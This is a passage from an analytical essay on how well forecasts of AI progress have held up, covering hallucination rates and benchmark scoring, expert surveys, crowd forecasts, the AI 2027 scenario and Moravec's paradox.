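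Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in thousands of places, but they are much more likely to make a mistake about the birthday of someone mentioned only in a single obituary. This fits Bender's prediction that the remaining errors would be in obscure matters.

### Why later training doesn't remove them

Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and at this stage they could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though perhaps less than it would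 give a fair answer containing a false statement.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so guessing pays only when the model is more confident than the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

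| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model with 80% confidence in its answer should give it at a threshold of 75%, where answering gains 0.2 points on average. It should not answer at a threshold of 90%, where answering loses one point on average. With no penalty for wrong answers, it should always answer, however low its confidence.

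Which of the two small OpenAI models scores better on SimpleQA depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a one-point penalty, both models score below the zero that a program would get by answering "I don't know" to every question. They might do better if the instructions stated the penalty, as the researchers recommend, because the models could then adjust how often they guess.

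### Objections to this account

Kalai and colleagues accept that the mathematics of the first stage applies to pretrained models, but the public uses models that have had more training and can often search the web. They point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. Atsushi Suzuki, a mathematician at the University of Hong Kong, similarly argues in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a proof that hallucinations are inevitable can't explain the problems people have in practice.

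Another objection concerns the meaning of "fact". *Innovation* (2026) examines Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier framework, which the 2025 paper builds on. That framework counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the range of documents that the training text comes from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors directly, but it still treats every error as equally bad, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely made up.

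The argument about benchmarks has less support than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores, but they did not measure the effect of scoring rules by training two otherwise identical models under different ones. OpenAI got gpt-5-thinking-mini to decline half of the SimpleQA questions while most benchmarks still gave no credit for declining, so a company can evidently reduce guessing before other organizations change their tests. It may be reluctant to do so because customers might not want an assistant that declines half of their hard questions. The benchmarks probably encourage guessing, but nobody has shown that they are the main cause.

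### How the forecasts did

Altman was partly right, but late. When his two years ran out in June 2025, OpenAI's newest reasoning models were hallucinating more on the company's own tests than o1 had. The GPT-5 models, released two months later, hallucinated much less, so "a much, much better place" is a fair description of late 2025. He was wrong that people would have stopped talking about hallucinations. That September, OpenAI itself called them "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". The same month, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* described the industry's progress over three years as only "a moderate reduction".

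Bender and LeCun set no dates. Every leading model still hallucinates sometimes, so "this isn't fixable" remains true if "fixed" means never hallucinating. Only a model that never made a mistake could disprove that claim, so it is as safe a prediction as Brooks's "no earlier than" dates. If they meant that error rates would stay too high for the models to be useful, the fall in those rates since 2025 counts against them.

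Suleyman's forecast failed under either reading of his date. At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 still made a major error in about one response in 17, even on ordinary questions. Only 0.8% of its individual claims were wrong, which could perhaps count as "largely eliminated", but in June 2026 the later GPT-5.5 still gave false answers to 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to answer correctly.

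Hallucination rates did fall, so the main problem with his forecast was the word "eliminated". Between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by about two-thirds in four months, and a forecast of a drop that large would have looked good. Eliminating hallucinations requires an error rate near zero, which is far harder to reach because a model must also get nearly all the rare cases right. For questions answered from memory, his date was also too early. The first result close to his description is Gemini 4 Carbon's in November 2026, almost a year after even the later reading of his deadline.

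## Does the pattern appear in systematic sets of forecasts?

Many of the forecasts described so far are famous because they were badly wrong, so they are a poor sample. A fairer test would use questions written in advance and score all of them, not just the interesting ones. Five sets of forecasts come close to this. Each covers several subjects, so they also show how the same people did on different kinds of question.

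### A tournament with no overall bias

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes for the forecasters. The questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer, and Prieto worked out the percentile at which each outcome fell in the crowd's final forecast. The questions were of four kinds:

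- the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks
- computing power, such as the performance of graphics chips per dollar or the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers
- the number of new papers in particular fields of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies

Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to look for bias across all 69 questions together. If the forecasts are good, 30% of outcomes should fall below the 30th percentile, 60% below the 60th, and so on. The test measures the largest gap between these expected shares and the actual ones. With 69 questions, a gap must exceed roughly 1.36/√69, or 16 percentage points, to be significant at the 5% level, and the largest gap was smaller than that.

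The result changed when Prieto separated the four kinds of question. The crowd had underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted computing power and the number of papers. It had also slightly overpredicted the economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain. The 95% confidence interval for the average percentile on benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. In a regression, all three of the other categories had significantly lower percentiles than benchmarks (p < 0.01). The regression treats the questions as independent, but one strong new model can raise several benchmark scores at once.

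This is good statistical evidence that the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, but it shows much less about real-world use. Prieto doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI progress. The supercomputers on the list mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference dates than on the growth of a field. Economic indicators come closest to measuring AI's usefulness, but the bias in those forecasts was unclear. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

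The crowd was not very accurate in either direction. About 30% of its forecasts did worse than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the permitted range. When it was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th percentiles, although with good forecasts four times as many outcomes would fall in the wider band. Prieto found no obvious common cause behind the biggest errors. He also found no bias in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, but with only 34 resolved questions he could not compare subjects.

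### Researchers' milestones in 2016 and 2022

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also looks unbiased as a whole. Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine, by giving each milestone a rough probability based on their answers and adding up the probabilities. Some of his rulings were debatable, and he thought the true number reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

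The probabilities were sensible too. AI reached four of the eight milestones that the researchers had given at least a 50% chance, six of the 20 given a 10% to 49% chance, and none of the four given less than a 10% chance.

Besides changing the forecasts by a fifth, Levermore tried multiplying the length of every forecast by 1.5, which worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.26. Dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. In another version of the review, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), the original score is 0.19, and changing the forecasts in either direction also makes it worse. The test is cruder than it looks because the surveyed researchers often gave round numbers. Seventeen of their dates for a 10% or 50% chance were exactly five years away, so making the forecasts even a fifth longer pushes all 17 past Levermore's cut-off of five and a half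 years.

He then shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, just once, and got a score of 0.31, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. Another shuffle would give a somewhat different score, but the result still suggests that the researchers had some idea of which abilities would come first.

Their errors differed by subject. Of the six milestones that arrived before their median dates, four involved text or code: writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The other two were transcribing speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle. Of the four overdue milestones, one involved laundry and three involved video games. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The survey covered only what would be feasible, so the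 speed at which people adopt new technology doesn't explain this difference.

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022, with the same questions and 738 researchers, most of whom had not taken part in 2016. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened by June 2023. These are the nine milestones that he counted as met in both comparisons:

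| Milestone | Met | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | mid-2026 |
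| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its choice of moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

Of the 32 forecasts from 2016, Alexander counted six that were too early and six that were too late, though by his table between five and eight milestones came late, depending on whether a delay of a year or less counts. The 2022 forecasts were too late for all nine milestones. The researchers had given eight of those milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so early.

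AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey began. Some of the researchers surveyed may have assumed that those three questions were about something harder than what AI could already do. That can't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met within four months of the survey's end, because nobody had achieved those at the time of the survey. The researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

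Alexander's result is still somewhat one-sided. No median date in the 2022 survey was earlier than 2024, so in June 2023 he could find milestones that were met early but none that were late. But he may have undercounted the early ones. He counts speech transcription and the video task as met in his comparison for 2016 but not in his comparison for 2022. Including them would raise the number of early milestones from nine to eleven.

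He attributes the worse forecasts in 2022 to people who have no clear view of a problem and give an answer that sounds reasonable. Someone might always say "six years" for a problem that seems hard but not impossible. If AI solves the problem in 2023, a person who said this in 2016 was one year out, while a person who said it in 2022 was five years out, though both used the same rule. The median forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, compared with six years if everyone had used this rule and none if nobody had and nothing surprising had happened.

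After a year with ChatGPT, researchers expected most AI milestones sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasts for 21 of 32 milestones moved earlier between the 2022 survey and the October 2023 survey, and that the average date moved one year earlier. Even so, for 15 of the 18 tasks compared with the 2016 survey, the 2023 forecasts were later than the 2016 ones.

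This makes the good results from 2016 less impressive. Many of the researchers' answers were between five and ten years, and language models happened to improve greatly about six years later. A group that habitually gave such answers could look well calibrated or far too pessimistic, depending on the year they were surveyed.

One of the survey's largest errors was not yet apparent in 2023. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to take 50 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and in 2022 the forecast was still as late as 2037. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. That may not meet the milestone, because in Levermore's summary the AI must also come up with the theorem, and mathematicians had posed this problem long before. But the 2016 forecast was probably decades too late.

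### One crowd on test scores, revenue and public opinion

The forecasting website AI Digest ran the survey for 2025 in which the same 421 people predicted both test scores and effects on the world. Epoch AI published the starting values, median forecasts and outcomes. To compare errors in different units, one can divide the actual gain by the predicted gain:

ratio = (outcome − starting value) / (median forecast − starting value)

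A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, a ratio above 1 means underprediction, and a ratio below 1 means overprediction. Many respondents also gave an 80% range for each answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges included the outcome.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio | Ranges that included it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 | 70% |
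| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 | 86% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 | 87% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 | 73% |

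The crowd underpredicted revenue the most, the opposite of what the conventional wisdom would suggest. Its benchmark forecasts were too low on two tests, too high on one and nearly perfect on two. It overpredicted public concern, but only by about 1.4 percentage points, so the ratio of 0.15 makes that error look worse than it was. For public concern, 73% of the ranges included the outcome, close to the 80% that should have, compared with only 58% for revenue.

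Some of these results depend on the starting value. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. From that score, the crowd predicted a rise of 16.3 points and the actual rise was 9.2, so the ratio of actual to predicted rise falls from 0.78 to 0.56. Some respondents still reasoned from the old figure of 55%, which probably lowered the median forecast, but the median was still too high.

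The survey's starting figure for revenue was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, the companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion. Putting that figure into the formula raises the ratio to 2.5, but this is unfair to the forecasters, who would probably have predicted more if they had known it. Their median implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion and a ratio of 1.56. Revenue grew 4.75-fold, so the crowd underpredicted it by any of these measures, but less badly than the original figures suggest.

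The FrontierMath forecast was also partly lucky. The median was about 30% below the final score among respondents who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

The OSWorld result is less certain because the test's developers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites. Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3%, which would give a ratio of 1.18. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, describes this as a general problem, since scores on different versions of a benchmark are not always comparable and testing methods also change.

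Epoch AI suggests two main reasons for the Cybench error. Some respondents based their forecasts on reasoning that the test would be hard, rather than on the trend in its scores. Many also expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test because these might bring more scrutiny, but Anthropic published one.

The crowd also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These probabilities add up to about one and a half expected increases, but OpenAI raised all three ratings. The crowd therefore underpredicted here too, though three decisions by one company are not much evidence.

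The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected such machines later, which suggests that a more sceptical group may not have predicted benchmarks too low and revenue lower still.

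Cotra finished third out of the 421, and her errors reversed the usual pattern even more clearly. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was little more than half the actual figure. She had multiplied the survey's starting value by the growth she expected. With the better starting value, the same growth would have given about $24 billion, still too low.

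### A scenario graded by its speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It includes many figures that its writers can check, and they grade it by comparing the speed of actual progress with the speed in the scenario. If AI takes four months to make progress that takes two months in the scenario, its pace is 0.5.

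AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 0.65 times the predicted pace. That figure depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concern computing power, so the writers averaged over categories instead.

In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

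The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work, where progress had been only 17% as fast as predicted. In replies to an article on the blog Second Thoughts, the scenario's writers said this was mostly because they now thought they had overestimated how much AI was helping in April 2025. The speed-up had since grown at roughly the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point.

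By spring 2026, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and valuations had roughly caught up. In August, AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's. Part of that improvement came from a change in method, since the new grades left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one that had been so far off. The largest error was now in public attention to AI, which a poll showed had not grown as it does in the scenario. AI Futures Project suspected that it had picked a poor measure.

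Three months later the gap seemed to have closed, at least on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

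An outsider's tally from April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker: one year of predictions vs reality*, covers 53 predictions, many of them without numbers. It lists 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were just starting to come true or too early to judge.

The scenario describes a possible future that was faster than some of its writers expected. It has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, for example, while Eli Lifland's median date for this was 2030. A pace below 1 therefore also doesn't show that the writers' median forecasts were too optimistic.

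In both the AI Digest survey and the scenario, forecasts for 2025 were too high for SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about AI, and too low for revenue. The two results are not independent, because the forecasts cover the same benchmark and overlapping companies, and they come from a fairly small community of people who expect advanced AI soon and read one another's work.

### Yes-or-no predictions

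The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. Its writers grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict.

They also sorted the first 59 predictions by topic. Counting a partial hit as half, they were right on 75% of predictions about industry, 63% about research, 44% about hardware, 38% about investment, and 38% about geopolitics. The industry category includes the adoption of AI products, so these figures aren't evidence that real-world use was harder to predict than research.

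The categories mix different things, however. Industry also covers start-up funding, and some predictions about products are under media. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the wording of all 69, which makes it possible to sort them again by what each one says will happen:

| Subject | Total | Hits | Partial | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical results | 20 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 68% |
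| Products and their use | 13 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| Money, companies, chips and governments | 36 | 15 | 9 | 12 | 54% |

Sorted this way, the predictions about use did worse than those about technical results, as conventional wisdom suggests. But there are only 13 of them, and changing two misses to hits would nearly close the gap. Some predictions, such as one about a group spending more than $1 billion to train a single model, could also go in either of two rows. The safest conclusion is that any difference is too small to detect in this set.

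It is even harder to tell whether the predictions were generally too optimistic. In 22 of the 23 misses, something the writers expected did not happen in time. The exception was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, when it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. This imbalance isn't strong evidence of overprediction, because it follows from the form of the questions. A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only if the event is late or never happens, whereas Brooks's "no earlier than" dates can fail only if the event comes early.

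Some of the hits were underpredictions. In 2022 the writers expected one of the largest technology companies to invest more than $1 billion in a company developing general AI, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The same year they predicted that new tools for generating audio would attract more than 100,000 developers, and two companies soon each claimed over a million users. Both predictions count as hits, although a forecast with a median near the stated figure would have been far too low.

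### Who forecast, and which forecasts people remember

The best-known underpredictions come from crowds and surveys, such as the forecasts for MATH and the 2022 survey of researchers, while the best-known overpredictions come from company heads, such as Musk on driverless taxis and Suleyman on hallucinations. The two groups differ in who made the forecasts as well as in subject, so the subject may explain little of the difference in their errors.

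The way people collect examples makes this worse. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 failed predictions made since 1950 by researchers, company founders and commentators. The 12 from the past decade are mostly about cars, jobs, agents and human-level AI. The list has one failed prediction per person, so it can't show how often any of them was right, and it can't include anything that arrived earlier than predicted.

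Other sources select forecasts that were too late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes AI as having "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and cites the MATH and MMLU forecasts and the 2022 survey as examples. Those forecasts did underestimate progress, but researchers in the 2016 survey, which falls within the same decade, were too early about as often as they were too late.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares how different groups' forecasts held up over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, whose predictions for the next six months typically came true in six to 18 months. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, found that his own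 figures were also too low. His comparison covers a short period of fast progress, and the company heads who predicted driverless cars in the 2010s were wrong by much more than a year.

Arranging the earlier examples by forecaster and subject shows how the usual comparison can mislead:

| Forecasters | Tests and technical feats | Use and effects |
|---|---|---|
| Crowds, surveys and panels | Too late or too low: MATH, Python code, the 2022 milestones. Too early: laundry, Angry Birds | Too low: AI companies' revenue. Too high: public concern |
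| Company heads and their companies | Too early: OpenAI's Dota target, an end to hallucinations | Too early: driverless taxis, office agents |

People who hold the conventional view compare underpredictions by crowds and surveys (top left) with overpredictions by company heads (bottom right). Company heads were too early in both columns, which suggests that some of their errors reflect who they are and what they stand to gain. Crowds and surveys made some predictions that were too early and some that were too late in both columns. The evidence on company heads is much weaker, though, because nobody recorded all their predictions and scored them.

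### The same forecasters on both sides

Comparing forecasts within one group removes this problem, and some of the pattern remains. The Metaculus crowd underpredicted benchmarks while overpredicting papers and computing power. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too late on text and code but too early on laundry. Laundry is only one robotics task, however. Their forecast for running was very good, and their forecast for LEGO is not yet clearly wrong. The LEAP experts underpredicted performance on difficult programming problems and probably overpredicted driverless rides in 2027. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same participants underpredicted AI test scores and overpredicted two climate technologies, which suggests that people may expect too much of new physical technology in general.

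The evidence does not support the broader claim that people expect AI to be more useful than it turns out to be. One group of forecasters predicted both test scores and revenue, its only direct measure of demand for AI, and it underestimated revenue the most. Forecasts of public attention in 2025 were clearly too high, but public attention measures how much people worry about technology, not how useful AI is to them.

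Games don't fit the pattern either. The researchers whose forecasts for text were too late made a forecast for Angry Birds that was too early. Angry Birds is software with a clear score and nothing physical to control, so if forecasts were too late for tests and too early for the real world, this one should have been too late.

Accuracy varied by year as well as by subject. Benchmark forecasts were too low in 2021 and 2022 but close for 2025. By late 2024, people who followed AI forecasting had known about the MATH result for more than two years, and some may have corrected for it. That would explain why the crowd's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, although the forecasters also differed from year to year.

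Cotra's forecasts help a little here because she is one person writing about several years. She felt she had made the usual errors before 2025, though she had no written predictions to check. Her errors for 2025 were in the opposite direction. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. In *Hurtling through 2026* on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that by early March this forecast already looked clearly too low.

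## Human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry well before it could write simple Python programs, but it learned to write the programs first. Most people can fold a shirt while thinking about something else, but they need months to learn to program. Perhaps the researchers, like many other forecasters, assumed that tasks that are easy for people would be easy for machines.

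### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers have warned since the 1980s against using human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is the claim that what humans find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse.

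Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made a similar claim in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", and that we notice simple mental processes that go wrong more than complex ones that work perfectly. The psychologist Steven Pinker left out Moravec's qualifications when he wrote in 1994 that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

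Moravec explained the paradox by evolution, in roughly these steps:

1. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make those skills very efficient.
2. The brain carries out these old skills unconsciously, so they feel effortless.
3. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has barely begun to improve it, so people reason slowly and with effort.
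4. The effort a task takes therefore reflects how well evolution has prepared the brain for it, not how much computation it needs.
5. A machine starts without this inheritance. Its designers have to supply all the computation that people do unconsciously, but they may need very little for a task such as long division.

### What it implies about forecasts

The paradox is about how hard tasks are, so using it to predict errors in forecasts requires a further assumption about forecasters. If they assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines, and likewise for easy tasks, their dates should be too late for tasks that people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and too early for tasks that people find easy, such as walking and seeing.

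Programs from the first decades of AI research could solve some algebra and geometry problems, and many leading researchers assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow. Their predictions were decades too early. Brooks later wrote that his predecessors had thought of intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", so telling a cup from a chair did not seem to require intelligence.

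Chess does not fit this pattern, because people find it hard and Herbert Simon's forecast for it was still 30 years too early. In 1965 he also predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. He seems to have been too optimistic about AI in general, not just about tasks people find easy. Computers did win at chess long before robots could do housework, as Moravec's order implies, but a forecaster who gets the order right can still be wrong about the dates by decades.

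Among the 2016 forecasts about movement, the one for folding laundry was years too early, but the one for a robot outrunning the fastest humans was almost exactly right, even though running is a very old skill.

David Levy's forecast for Go shows that the paradox can also mislead people who accept its lesson. Levy argued that strong players cannot explain what makes a position good, which is close to Minsky's point and to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". But AlphaGo did not need players' explanations, because it learned from examples.

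### Has anyone tested it?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in early 2026 that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he proposed plotting how hard each task in a sample is for people against how hard it is for AI. Choosing the sample is difficult. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them without anyone noticing. Others seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, so few serious researchers work on them. Researchers mostly discuss the remaining tasks, which are hard for people or for AI but not both.

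A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard, so that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. If researchers ignore nine-tenths of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, 220 tasks remain. The correlation among them is

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) = −0.82

which looks like strong support for the paradox. Even if the two kinds of difficulty started out moderately correlated, at +0.33, the same neglect would turn the figure into −0.67.

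Forecasters mostly ask about interesting tasks, and the paradox doesn't help them with those either. A task can only go into the "hard for people, easy for AI" group once someone knows that it is easy for AI, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which planned how to stack blocks and worked only in small worlds with complete rules. Narayanan argues that reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may still depend on older abilities. The Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 shows that AI can now reason far beyond chess or stacking blocks. It doesn't settle the question, because a computer can't check a legal argument the way it can check a proof.

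He thinks the paradox has led people to expect superhuman reasoning too soon and to feel too safe from a sudden advance in robotics. Someone who believes in the paradox might therefore make the opposite errors from someone who judges a task's difficulty for machines by the effort it takes humans.

### Language, images and the supply of examples

Machines have not acquired skills in the order that evolution would suggest. Recognising objects is one of the oldest animal skills, and people cited it as an example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks became much better at it. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but had not yet thought of using graphics chips for AI. Young children learn to talk without lessons, yet language is now one of AI's strengths. Speech transcription was among the milestones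 that arrived before the 2016 survey's median date.

The supply of training examples may explain these cases better. The internet holds huge amounts of text and many captioned pictures, but there is no comparable record of what fingers feel when folding shirts. A Go program can produce its own examples by playing itself. The most famous underprediction also fits this explanation, since much of Minerva's jump on MATH came from extra training on mathematical text.

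This account partly resembles Moravec's. He wrote that the brain's older parts contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", which is another kind of supply of examples. But he expected old skills to stay hard, while the supply of examples can change quickly, for instance if companies start recording people doing housework. The account also doesn't explain why driverless taxis were years late, even though companies have recorded enormous amounts of driving.

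### Measuring difficulty for people and machines

One can also compare how difficult people and models find questions that both have answered. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) does this for 32 models from 2020 to 2023, using addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and tasks that involve editing or rearranging information. Each question's difficulty score is the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. For example, unscrambling "efe" scores 18 and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50.

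In nearly every case, the models did worse as the questions became harder for people, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty. None of Meta's Llama models got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3,913 and 92. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often than versions without that training, but their errors matched human difficulty less closely.

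Much newer models still fail at some things that people find easy. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a catch. For example, when someone wants to wash their car at a car wash very close by, a model may recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. The weaker open models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual set of failures. How hard a question is for machines therefore depends partly on which model is answering.

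METR's time horizons also depend on the fact that AI agents fail more often at software tasks that take people longer.

These results suggest that human difficulty is a good guide within one kind of task, even if it is a poor one between kinds. Other studies have found nearly the reverse. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave models six tests designed for children. The tests that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, with exceptions such as mental rotation (imagining an object turned round), where models did very badly. But within each test, how hard a question was for people was only weakly related to how hard it was for models. People did relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

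*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found little agreement within tests. It estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. In the simplest version of this method, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. On a set of school science questions, these estimates had only a weak link with human measures of difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most of the correlations were near zero or negative.

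Across different tasks, *HUME* (2025) ranked 19 combinations of task and language by human score and by model score, and found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. This looks like evidence against Moravec, who would expect a negative correlation, but both studies used tests that people and models could take on a screen, so they can't show whether folding laundry is harder for machines than algebra.

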